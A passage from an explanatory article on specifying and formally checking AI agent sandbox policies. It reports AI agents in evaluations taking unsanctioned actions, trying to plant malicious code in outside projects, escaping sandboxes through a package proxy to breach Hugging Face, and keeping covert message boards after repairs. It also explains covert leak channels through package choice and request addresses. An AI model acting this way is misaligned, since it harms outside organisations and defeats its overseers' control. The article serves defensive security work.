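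The permission was open in all 122 runs, yet 112 of them contained no unsanctioned action that the Institute identified. Someone who picked five of the 122 at random would find all five clean about 65% of the time:

(112 × 111 × 110 × 109 × 108) ÷ (122 × 121 × 120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 0.65

It would take a random sample of 31 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

These were cyber evaluations of several models, not tests of the sandbox, and the agents were trying to solve the challenge. A red team told to misuse the internet connection would presumably have done so sooner. The 65% also applies only to a draw from these records. It does not predict the next five runs, which might not be independent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes one agent that deliberately left its GitHub login in a public place for other agents on the same challenge, and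 AISI confirms that later agents reused what it had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

The result depended heavily on the model. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest came from nine runs of Mythos 5. The Institute did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs. Five Mythos 5 runs picked at random would all be clean about 29% of the time, compared with about 86% for five GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that the 17 actions by one model and 2 by the other are counts, not rates, because the Institute's report does not establish that the two ran under matching conditions. One Mythos 5 agent also took most of the actions.

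A later experiment provides a fairer comparison. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 hacking challenges, each with a specified target. They told the model about earlier failed attempts and recorded whether it went on to attack software projects outside the task. Every run was simulated, so no real project was at risk. The last column of the table shows how often, at the rates they reported, five runs of each model would include no attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

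| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Chance that five runs are all clean, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 95% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 99% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 100% |

An owner who tested such an environment with GPT-5.5 would have seen 500 clean runs in the same scenarios where Mythos 5 attacked an outsider in most of its runs. The calculation treats runs as independent, although each model ran every scenario at least twice. The figure for GPT-6 Astra needs particular care, because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

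The value of a clean run also depends on the models' stated reasons for not attacking. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models of this kind might attack more often where attacking is easier. A clean record from GPT-5.5 may therefore not predict how a more capable replacement would behave. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5 did, and the experimenters could not tell whether they held back because they had better values or because they were better at detecting tests.

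### The scorer has to recognise the act

The calculations so far have assumed that the scorer records every violation. But the owner learns only that the scorer recorded none, and it may have missed some. If it misses violations at random, catching each with probability d, then q in the blind-spot formula becomes q × d. The tester can compensate by making more attempts. If the scorer catches half of the violations, the tester needs about twice as many attempts for the same evidence.

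A scorer that misses the same act every time, such as one that judges by the written policy, has the same effect as a blind attacker. Its blindness counts toward s, because more attempts cannot reduce it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacker is blind to uploads and, independently, a 20% chance that the scorer is. The test works only if neither is blind, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. This raises s from 0.30 to 0.44, and the lowest doubt that clean runs can leave an owner who started at 50% rises from 23% to about 31%. If the scorer is certain to miss uploads, s is 1 and a clean run is no evidence about them.

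For this reason, the July runs could easily have been recorded as clean. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. According to AISI, no monitoring built for the evaluation tracked the agents as they worked. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff then reviewed the full set of runs through automated scanning and expert reading. That review produced the count of 112 clean runs, and the true count is lower if the reviewers missed an action in any of them. AISI has also begun to audit its older evaluations, and iTnews reports that the institute has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts.

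SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems, about one in 47,000. At that rate, 500 runs would contain no such case about 99% of the time. The rate could have been much higher in a faulty test environment, because the average covers many environments and most of them may have had no route to real systems. Two of the affected organisations learned of the activity only when someone told them.

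## Writing down the intended policy

A red team that doesn't know the owner forbids uploads may never try one, and its scorer may not count one as a violation. Both need the intended policy in writing, as does anyone who runs a specification check. The owner therefore has to write a statement of intent, a separate document that the sandbox never reads.

Rashidi's survey found that research on enforcement takes a correct policy for granted, so it offers little help with writing one. The mechanisms range from logical rules to permissions that expire when a subtask ends, but none of the papers studies an author who writes contradictory rules, or who grants a broad permission in a hurry because a narrow one takes more work. The search was not exhaustive, so such studies may exist.

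The ShellSieve study of denylists comes closest in the survey. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, count a denylist as fragile if it misses at least one command that does what the list's author wanted to prevent. The share of fragile lists ranges from 69.0% to 98.6% across seven file operations, such as reading and deleting, and each percentage covers only the lists that target that operation.

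### A procedure, applied to the package mirror

The company with the package mirror could write its statement in five steps.

1. List what needs protection. The company has private code in the work folder, any keys and passwords the agent can read, and the packages on the mirror, which other programs install and run.
2. List the effects that could harm each item. An outsider could obtain the code or a key, and the agent could corrupt or delete the code. The agent could also replace a package on the mirror, and every program that installed it would then run the replacement.
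3. State each prohibition as a property of effects, without mentioning settings. "No byte from the work folder reaches another organisation" is a property of effects. "Only the mirror is reachable, on port 443" is a setting.
4. Add examples of requests that must succeed and requests that must fail.
5. Have someone who has not seen the configuration write the statement or review it.

The prohibition quoted in step 3 would suit a company that allows its code to be shared internally. This company is stricter and wants no data to leave the sandbox, even for the mirror. Both companies could use the same network rule, so nobody could tell from the rule which of them had a policy gap. Step 2 also gives a reason to forbid uploads that is unrelated to secrecy. Even the less strict company would not want an agent to replace a package that other programs install.

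The policy needs examples of permitted work as much as it needs prohibitions, because a sandbox that blocked everything would satisfy every prohibition. Examples are most useful in pairs that differ in one respect.

| Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|
| Download a package from the mirror | Upload a file to the mirror |
| Request a package by its name | Request an address that contains text from the work folder |
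| Install a package that the mirror holds | Use the mirror to fetch a page from the internet |
| Delete a file in the work folder | Delete a file outside the work folder |

Writing the examples can expose a mistake in the statement. Taken literally, "no data leaves the sandbox" forbids package downloads, because the agent has to send the package's name to the mirror. The owner has to add an exception, such as letting the agent send the name and version of a package on the company's list in a fixed-format request.

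### Naming effects or naming commands

A prohibition on a command covers one way of causing harm. Chen and Lin describe a project whose denylist names six commands for printing the contents of .env files, which often hold passwords and keys. The list omits the ordinary commands for copying and comparing files, which can print the same contents. To completely block reading a file on a standard Linux system, denylist authors would have had to add 217 commands on average. They leave some of those commands off partly because the agent needs them for other uses.

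The statement "The agent never obtains the contents of a .env file" covers all these commands, including any that a later update installs. The written policy can deny access to the file itself, whichever program tries to read it. Working out which settings produce this effect is harder than copying a list of commands. But the statement stays the same when the tools change, and a reviewer can agree or disagree with it without knowing what each command does.

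### What an allowed service can reach

A prohibition on effects also has to cover those the agent can cause through other machines. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside sandboxes. They had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package proxy, which could reach the internet.

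The agents escaped through the proxy by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in it, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. A specification check based on the assumption that the proxy only supplied packages would have passed. One rule let agents contact the proxy and another blocked everything else, so under that assumption no request from an agent could reach the internet.

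A better statement of intent could have made someone ask what would happen if the proxy misbehaved, although it would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. A reader is more likely to ask this if the policy is "nothing the agent does causes traffic to the internet, directly or through another service" than if it is "the agent cannot connect to the internet". OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule that prohibits both direct and "transitive" internet access for high-risk work.

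In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), GitLab's security researchers warn that if a program can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach. They recommend blocking the proxy functions that a download client never uses, and limiting the proxy's own connections to the package registries it serves. With that limit, an agent that took over the proxy could have reached far fewer destinations.

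The agents also communicated with one another, and did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do so. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them fully from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents posted messages by creating directories in the proxy's cache, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. These figures are approximate because the investigators had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

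The message board was a policy gap because the configuration permitted the messages even though OpenAI wanted the agents isolated. Agents had built an earlier board in May by writing files to the proxy, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to install packages.

Repairs that remove one means of communication can leave another. On 5 and 6 July, after finding that agents had taken administrator control of the proxy, OpenAI's staff removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the types of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents started a new board, storing messages in directory names instead of files. The leaders responsible for incident response had not known that the earlier board existed. A written requirement that agents cannot exchange information would have given staff something to test each repair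 against.

The company with the mirror faces the same risk, so its policy statement should add that the agent cannot use the mirror to relay requests or leave messages for other agents.

### Default deny or default allow

Nobody can list every request in advance, so the owner also needs a default for the rest. Under default deny, a forgotten permission blocks some work and whoever needs it done will complain, whereas a forgotten prohibition under default allow creates a policy gap that may go unnoticed. The owner therefore has good reason to deny by default anything that crosses the sandbox boundary, such as network traffic or access to other folders. Inside the work folder, allowing by default is easier to justify if the company keeps backups that the agent cannot reach.

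A single policy can contain both defaults. The mirror company's network rule denies every host except one, then allows any traffic to that host on port 443. An owner who calls the sandbox "default deny" would be right about hosts but wrong about what the agent can do with the permitted one.

An owner can have a person approve or deny each unlisted request, but should not count on these prompts to catch whatever the statement left out. Chen and Lin cite data on Claude Code showing that users accept 93% of approval requests, and they conclude that asking users is largely the same as allowing the requests. Many of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

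### Finding the narrowest grant that works

Default deny encourages the owner to grant as little as possible, and at some point the agent can no longer do its job. The owner can look for that point by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and checks whether the agent can still finish the same task. It does this to catch malicious rule files. Rule files, such as AGENTS.md, sit in a code repository and tell agents how to work on the project. An owner could use the same idea to test the permissions in a sandbox policy.

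In the main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The rule file also contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside machine. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the machine. Aletheia runs the task four times, once with all three permissions and three times with a different one removed. It restores the project to its original state before every run, and the agent sees the upload instruction each time.

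Aletheia calls a permission unnecessary if the finished code passes the same functional tests with and without it. It also checks that removing the permission reduced the agent's access. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder, so passing the tests in that case would not show that the permission was unnecessary.

The method flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 benign ones, a false alarm rate of 3.5%. It took an average of 44.35 seconds and US$0.22 per file. Shi and colleagues used the same small Python task, renaming a function, for every file. That task needs so little access that an unrelated upload is clearly unnecessary. Unnecessary uploads could be harder to identify in a task that involves publishing a package, which requires some uploads.

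An owner also cannot at once remove all the permissions that the method marks as unnecessary. If two editing tools can each do the renaming, the agent can lose either one but not both. A failed run does not prove that the missing permission was needed, because the agent may have failed for another reason. A successful run shows only that the agent met the requirements that the functional tests check.

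Aletheia would probably have missed the gap in the mirror company's policy. Its network permissions name a machine, a port and a protocol, so the connection to the mirror on port 443 is a single permission. Removing it blocks both downloads and uploads, so a task that needs a package fails and the owner learns nothing about uploads. To test uploads separately, the owner would have to split the permission in two, which they would think to do only after recognising uploads as a separate effect.

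### Properties that a sandbox can enforce

Some of the owner's wishes belong in the statement even though no sandbox can enforce them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed the limits of mechanisms that watch a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break the policy. A sandbox that refuses forbidden requests works in much the same way.

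Write P(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable", where a run is the whole sequence of steps that a program takes on one occasion. Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy has the following form:

- The program complies exactly when P(σ) is true for every run σ that it can produce. Each run can therefore be judged by itself.
- If P(σ) is false, some finite beginning of σ is already unacceptable, and P is false for every run that begins the same way. A violation therefore happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

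Computer scientists call a property of this form a safety property. "The agent never changes a file outside the work folder" is one, because the first such change violates it and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. So is "the agent sends nothing after it has read the signing key", although the sandbox has to record whether the agent has read the key. "The agent eventually finishes its task" is not a safety property, because the agent might still finish however long it has been working, so the sandbox can never detect a violation.

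A rule can have the form that Schneider requires and still be unenforceable if the sandbox can't check the facts it depends on. Suppose the owner wants everything in the agent's final report to be true. A false sentence breaks this rule at the moment the agent sends it, so the rule can have the right form. If the agent reports that all tests passed, a program could compare the claim with a log of the tests. But no log is enough to check a claim that a new design will be easy to maintain. The owner can instead require a separate program to attach the test log to each report, which is enforceable, and leave the other claims to a human reviewer.

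The owner can also tell the agent about wishes that the sandbox cannot enforce. In an experiment in Rashidi's survey, removing an explicit statement of the authorised scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Such instructions are worth giving, and AISI's staff had not specifically told their agents to leave real people alone. But a model can fail to follow them, so the owner should not record these wishes as guarantees of the sandbox.

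### Why one run cannot show that no information leaked

"No information leaks" does not have the form that Schneider requires, because nobody can judge it from one run. Suppose the agent reads a file containing a customer's name and then downloads package A from the mirror. If it would have downloaded A whatever the name was, the download reveals nothing about the name. But if it downloads A for names in the first half of the alphabet and B for the rest, anyone who can see the mirror's log and knows this rule learns which half the name is in.

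In both cases, the agent reads the same file and downloads the same package. The difference is in what the agent would have done if the name had been different. A policy against leaks has to require that any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an outside observer. A sandbox that monitors one run does not have the other run to compare it with.

This affects the mirror company's exception for package names. If the company's list has 1,024 packages, each choice of package can carry 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An agent could therefore pass on a 256-bit key in 26 downloads, each of which complies with the exception. The agents at OpenAI used this sort of channel in practice when they put messages into directory names.

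The company can choose a stricter rule that a sandbox can enforce, such as "once the agent has read private code, it makes no network requests". Each run can be judged by this rule alone, and the rule prevents leaks through package names. It also blocks every harmless download after that point, so the agent would have to stop if it needed another package. A less disruptive option is to have a script download a fixed set of packages before the agent starts. If neither option suits the work, the owner can accept the risk and record it in the policy statement, so that nobody later reads "no data leaves the sandbox" as a guarantee.

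### An author who has not seen the configuration

Someone who writes the intended policy just after reading the configuration is likely to describe what the configuration does. The engineer who opened port 443 to the mirror might write "the agent may use the mirror" as the intended policy. A specification check would then find no gap, because the policy would repeat the mistake in the rule. A colleague who starts from the list of things to protect is more likely to ask what "use" includes. An owner who works alone can get some of this benefit by writing the policy before choosing any settings.

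The policy's author will need to talk to other people, such as whoever runs the mirror. METR notes that Artifactory, as its investigators understood it, was not explicitly designed to stop users from communicating with each other through it. An administrator of such a service may well know this, while the person who writes the sandbox's network rules may not.

Larger organisations can bring in outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, and examine the permissions and security controls of the agents a company uses internally. In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is evidence that outsiders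 with good access find problems that insiders missed, although the pilot tested monitoring, not the wording of a policy.

Evaluators with that much access could read the configuration on their first day, but to write an independent statement of intent, they should interview the staff before opening it. Their statement will probably differ from the owner's in places. For example, one might forbid the agent to read the mirror's list of recent downloads, while the other does not mention it. The owner should settle each difference and add the decision to the examples before anyone turns the statement into formulas for a specification check.

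## Checking the written policy against the intended one

Once the intended policy is written down, the owner can run a specification check to look for policy gaps. One way is to translate both policies into formulas and run an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist. Z3 is a widely used SMT solver.

### The query

With W and I standing, as before, for what the written and intended policies permit, the query for a request r is the formula

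W(r) ∧ ¬I(r)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If some request makes the formula true, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns such a request as a witness to the policy gap. If no request does, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the intended policy permits everything that the written policy permits. The terms are easy to misread, because "satisfiable" sounds like good news but here means that there is a gap.

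The solver can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable without trying every value. For instance, if a formula requires a port number to be both 443 and below 100, the solver can reject it from those two constraints alone.

### The package mirror, worked through

For the company with the package mirror, three variables can describe a network request: the host h, the port p and the HTTP method m. The written policy permits any traffic to the mirror on port 443 and no other traffic:

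W: h = mirror ∧ p = 443

The company wants the agent only to download from the mirror. Downloads normally use the GET method, so the intended policy is

I: h = mirror ∧ p = 443 ∧ m = GET

The query combines W with the negation of I:

h = mirror ∧ p = 443 ∧ ¬(h = mirror ∧ p = 443 ∧ m = GET)

The bracketed part is false if at least one of its three conditions fails. The start of the formula already requires the host and port conditions to hold, so only the condition on the method can fail. The query reduces to

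h = mirror ∧ p = 443 ∧ m ≠ GET

This is satisfiable. The solver might return the mirror as host, 443 as port and PUT as method, which is an upload to the mirror. It could also return any other method except GET. If it returned HEAD, which requests information about a file without the file itself, the owner might decide HEAD is acceptable and add it to the intended policy.

If the owner blocked only the method in the witness, the solver would return another one, such as POST. A rule that permits only GET closes the gap.

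| Traffic to the mirror that the rule permits on port 443 | Condition on the method in the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | m ≠ GET | satisfiable, for example PUT |
| Any method except PUT | m ≠ PUT ∧ m ≠ GET | satisfiable, for example POST |
| GET only | m = GET ∧ m ≠ GET | unsatisfiable |

A rule that blocked all traffic would also make the query unsatisfiable. To detect that mistake, the owner can swap the policies and run I(r) ∧ ¬W(r), which finds requests that the company wants to allow but the written policy forbids. If the rule blocked everything, the solver would return a package download. With the GET-only rule, both queries are unsatisfiable, so the two policies agree on every combination of host, port and method. The variables don't include the requested address, so the formulas count every GET request to the mirror as a download, even one with stolen text in its address.

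### One query and 500 attempts

The red team reported no violation in 500 attempts, but the first query returned an upload. The written policy permits PUT requests to the mirror and the intended policy does not, so the solver finds the upload without anyone having to think of trying it. The check sends no requests, so an outage at the mirror or a model that refuses to cooperate does not affect it.

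An "unsatisfiable" result also covers all of the about 1.77 million combinations of three hosts, nine methods and 65,536 port numbers, as well as every other hostname the agent could use. It doesn't depend on whether an attacker fails to consider uploads, although a mistake in the formulas can hide a gap just as completely.

The query does not test the running software. If the written policy permits only GET but a bug in the filter lets PUT through, the query is still unsatisfiable. The red team's attempts could reveal that bug.

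A solver adds little to a careful reading of a policy this short, but it is more useful when several rules interact. ShoreGuard's *Policy Prover*, the guide to a checking tool for agent sandboxes, gives the example of a writable mount that overrides a read-only root directory, where each setting can look reasonable on its own.

### Access policies at Amazon

Amazon was running this kind of query on a large scale before coding agents were common. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, write policies that control who may use their files, message queues and other resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas and runs SMT solvers on them.

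An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny particular users particular actions on particular resources, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the statements that allow access, and D₁, D₂ and so on are those that deny it, the formula for the whole policy is

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

where ∨ means "or".

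One example in the paper uses a university course's files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that Y permits everything X permits. The reverse is false, because Y also lets students read other files, such as the class roster, and lets anyone who is not a student read the answers. If X is the intended policy and Y is the written one, a member of the public reading the answers is a witness to the mismatch. Someone who checked only that students couldn't read the answers would have approved Y.

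Another pair of policies shows how small the difference can be. Both are meant to let a message queue accept messages from one named source only. In one of them, the condition begins with the operator ForAllValues, which makes it apply only if the request names a source:

source given ⇒ source = mytopic

The arrow means "if … then". When a request includes no source, the "if" part is false, so the whole condition counts as true and anyone can send a message to the queue. Backes and colleagues report that some customers had written checks for suspicious patterns, such as wildcards, while others had tried to list every possible request. Pattern checks miss part of what a policy means, and listing every request quickly becomes impractical.

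The owner of an AWS resource can use Zelkova without learning formal logic, by writing the property as a second policy that serves as an upper limit. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy stays within that limit. To require that reads come only from the university's network, for example, the owner writes a limit that allows reads from that network and every other action from anywhere. The real policy then exceeds the limit only if it allows a read from outside the network. The mirror company could write its intended policy the same way, as a second set of sandbox rules that it never installs.

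By 2018, Zelkova was answering between a few million and tens of millions of queries a day. On a million randomly chosen questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. An internal AWS tool used it to scan the company's own accounts. The tool opened a ticket for the owner of each faulty policy and closed it once the owner had fixed the policy. The paper doesn't report how many faulty policies were found, so its figures are evidence of speed and wide use but not of harm prevented. Zelkova did not yet show users the offending request, which Backes and colleagues listed as future work.

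AWS has since built other services on Zelkova, including IAM Access Analyzer, which HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), the summary of a conference talk, describes as a service for auditing permissions. It summarizes who has access, which can help customers who have not written down a property to check. AWS also uses Zelkova to detect public access. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the definition of "public" had to work without extra information from the customer. AWS could write that property once for everyone, but a ban on uploads to one company's package mirror is too specific for that, so the company has to write it.

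### Checks for agent sandboxes

NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source system for running AI agents in sandboxes. A supervisor outside the agent's process checks outgoing requests against the policy. For types of traffic the owner has configured, it can allow reads and block writes through the same service, a distinction the mirror company's rule does not make.

OpenShell includes a policy prover that checks whether the permissions in its model stay within boundaries set by the operator. It either proves that they do or returns a concrete action that exceeds a boundary. NVIDIA says the check includes access contributed by service providers, which an owner could miss by reading only the rules they wrote.

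ShoreGuard offers four ready-made queries in version 0.30.2, and also uses Z3.

| Template | What a witness would show |
|---|---|
| can_exfiltrate | The agent can write data to a destination that is not on the allowlist |
| unrestricted_egress | A network rule allows every internet address on an unlimited range of ports |
| binary_bypass | The agent can run a program that is not on the allowlist |
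| write_despite_readonly | The agent can write a file although the root directory is read-only |

As with the query above, "SAT" means a witness exists, and the user sees it in a table with fields such as program, destination and port. "UNSAT" produces a green banner stating that the property holds.

Going by their descriptions, none of these templates would find the mirror company's gap. The closest is can_exfiltrate, but it does not count uploads to the mirror because the mirror is on the allowlist. The company would get a green banner for a weaker property than the one it wants.

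Other tools check rules about the order of events. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that assumes the agent itself may be hostile. Its model lists entities, such as files and network sockets, and assigns permissions on them to three scopes: downloaded scripts, the agent and the monitor that supervises it. The Z3 solver then checks a configuration against general rules. One rule is that a script never has more permissions than the agent, and the agent never has more than the monitor. Another lets the agent refer to a credential, for instance to log in to a service, without reading it. If a developer allows the agent to execute a downloaded script directly, the solver reports a violation, because such scripts must run in their own scope.

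Lu and colleagues show why a policy that ignores the order of events can be too restrictive. If the agent may both read a sensitive file and write to an outgoing socket, their basic model treats the file as leaked, because the agent could read it and then send it. By that standard, the mirror company's policy would fail even after the company narrowed it to GET, since the agent has to send something to request a package. They solve this with a rule that forbids outgoing traffic only after the agent has read the file. A separate component translates the rules into checks on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The paper reports no evaluation, so it is evidence that such rules can be written and checked, but not that agents can work well under them.

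### Checking a change to a policy

Agents often need permissions that the owner did not foresee, and each addition can allow access the owner did not intend. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional OpenShell feature that lets an agent propose a new rule after the sandbox denies a network request. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and an approved rule takes effect without a restart. The guide tells developers to approve a rule only if it matches the access they intend to grant, which makes their review a manual specification check.

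In the guide's example, an agent wants to update the documentation of a software project on GitHub. The proposed rule names the host, the port, the program, the PUT method and the project's docs folder. If the agent had instead proposed a rule covering the whole project, a query against the boundary "write only in docs" would be satisfiable, and the witness might be a change to a script that runs automatically whenever someone updates the code. A developer who read only the agent's explanation that it needed to update the documentation could easily miss that the rule allowed such a change.

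OpenShell can also draft proposals from a summary of denied requests. If it has samples of the requests, it can draft a rule with a method and path. Otherwise, the draft contains only the host, port and program. If a denied download from the package mirror led to a draft without a method and path, a developer who approved it would recreate the company's original gap. NVIDIA presents the prover's results as evidence for the people and AI systems that review proposed changes. In this case, a query against a boundary that forbids uploads would return a result for them to consider.

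Sometimes a change is meant to leave the policy's behaviour as it was. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verification framework for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a language for writing conditions in policies. One of its checks compares an old condition with a new one. In the announcement's example, the old condition allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an AI agent has shortened it to

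is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443

where && means "and" and || means "or". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new condition allows port 443 everywhere. The framework, which runs on Z3, returns the witness: port 443 outside production. A set of tests that covered only production would have passed both versions. Google argues that this risk grows when agents write policies, because an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests.

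The framework can also check a policy against a stated property. In another example, the property is that no workload should run unless it has been approved or an administrator requested it. The policy's first rule admits any privileged workload into production, so the framework returns a violation, a privileged production workload that was neither approved nor requested by an administrator. This check could have found the mistake before the policy admitted any workload, provided someone had written the property down.

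### When the solver gives no answer

A query can also end without a witness or a proof. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something the tool can't handle. ShoreGuard stops a query after five seconds by default and warns that policies with thousands of rules may need longer. If a query gives no answer, the policy remains unchecked. A longer time limit or a simpler policy may produce an answer.

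Wildcards are one cause of slow queries. In AWS policies, an asterisk stands for any number of characters and a question mark for exactly one. According to Backes and colleagues, these wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Two leading solvers could not determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. No such string exists, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can match the extra b.

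Amazon's engineers built an extension of Z3 for such patterns, and Zelkova runs it alongside the two standard solvers and uses the first answer. The extension was fastest on only 525 of a million sampled satisfiable queries, but the other two solvers often never finished those. Most owners of agent sandboxes can avoid the problem by using exact hostnames and few wildcards.

If a CEL policy calls a custom function that Google's framework has no model of, the solver can't tell what the function would return. When a possible violation depends on such a function, the framework reports "Inconclusive" instead of raising what might be a false alarm. Google says that every violation the framework reports is therefore real. However, an inconclusive result may still be hiding a real violation.

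The framework also limits how deeply it examines nested data, such as lists within lists, to limit the computation required. Backes and colleagues criticise an earlier policy checker for a similar limit, because a bounded search can miss a counterexample beyond the bound. An owner who relies on a "Verified" result needs to know whether it covers data nested more deeply than the limit.

A formula about one request also cannot express a ban on information leaks, because checking for a leak requires comparing two runs. The owner has to check a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on network requests after the agent has read private code.

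### Undecidability and restricted languages

More computing time can resolve some time-outs, but no general method can answer some questions about permissions. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this for systems in which users can change who has access to what. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands can test for rights, add or remove them, and create or destroy subjects and objects. In one example, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to execute one and read the other.

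A right leaks if some command puts it into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every starting table, whether some sequence of commands can make a particular right leak.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights to itself record the symbol on that square. An "own" right links each square to the next. The commands carry out the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can predict, for every table and set of commands,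 whether a right will leak.

The result does not rule out a proof for a particular system, and restrictions can make the question answerable. If every command performs only one basic operation, then a right that can leak at all can do so after a limited number of commands, at most

g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

where g is the number of kinds of right, |S₀| is the number of subjects at the start and |O₀| is the number of objects, counting subjects as objects too. With three kinds of right, four subjects and nine objects, the limit is 151 commands, so an algorithm can search all sequences up to that length. Harrison and colleagues considered this restriction too severe for realistic systems. If commands can't create anything, the table can take only finitely many forms, and the question is again decidable but PSPACE-complete. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, mentions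 another system from 1976 in which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size.

Zelkova avoids undecidability by solving a narrower problem. Its analysis covers a single request under a fixed policy, with no commands that could change the policy. The AWS policy language has no loops, and its conditions can compare numbers but not calculate with them. Backes and colleagues note that the resulting pattern-matching problems are decidable, although they can be slow to solve. The mirror company's query is simpler still, with one host, one port and a short list of methods.

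If the agent can obtain new permissions while it works, as with OpenShell's policy advisor, a series of approved changes might together permit a request that the intended policy forbids. The owner can prevent this for every modelled request, without predicting the series, by running the query on the complete new policy before each change takes effect and refusing any change that fails. AWS Config can run a similar check, using Zelkova, whenever a customer changes a policy, but that check comes after the change.

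This check does not cover permissions on other systems. Suppose the agent holds a GitHub token that lets it invite users to a project and set their permissions. More people could then read the code without any change to the sandbox's policy. The owner would have to check GitHub's permissions separately or give the agent a token that can't change them.

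## When the specification check misleads

After the repair, the mirror company's rule permits only GET requests to the mirror on port 443, and the specification check finds no gap between the rule and the stated policy. The agent can still leak data in the address of a download request, and the check misses this because its formulas have no variable for the address.

The solver correctly proved that the rule permits only GET requests. But the company wanted no data to leave the sandbox, and it used "the method is GET" as a stand-in for that. The I in the query is a formula that somebody wrote, and the usefulness of a proof about it depends on how closely the formula matches what the owner wants.

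The company can strengthen the formula with a variable a for the address and a list L of the addresses of approved packages. The stated policy becomes

h = mirror ∧ p = 443 ∧ m = GET ∧ a ∈ L

where ∈ means "is in". The GET-only rule does not restrict the address, so the query is satisfiable again, and the witness is a GET request for an address that is not on the list. A filter that compares addresses with the list would close this gap. But a request also has headers, and the choice of package can itself carry information. The solver can only reason about the parts of a request that someone has put into the formulas.

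### Containment verification, step by step

Moon and Varshney analyse where a system can be unsafe despite a correct proof. Their method, containment verification, applies to an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions.

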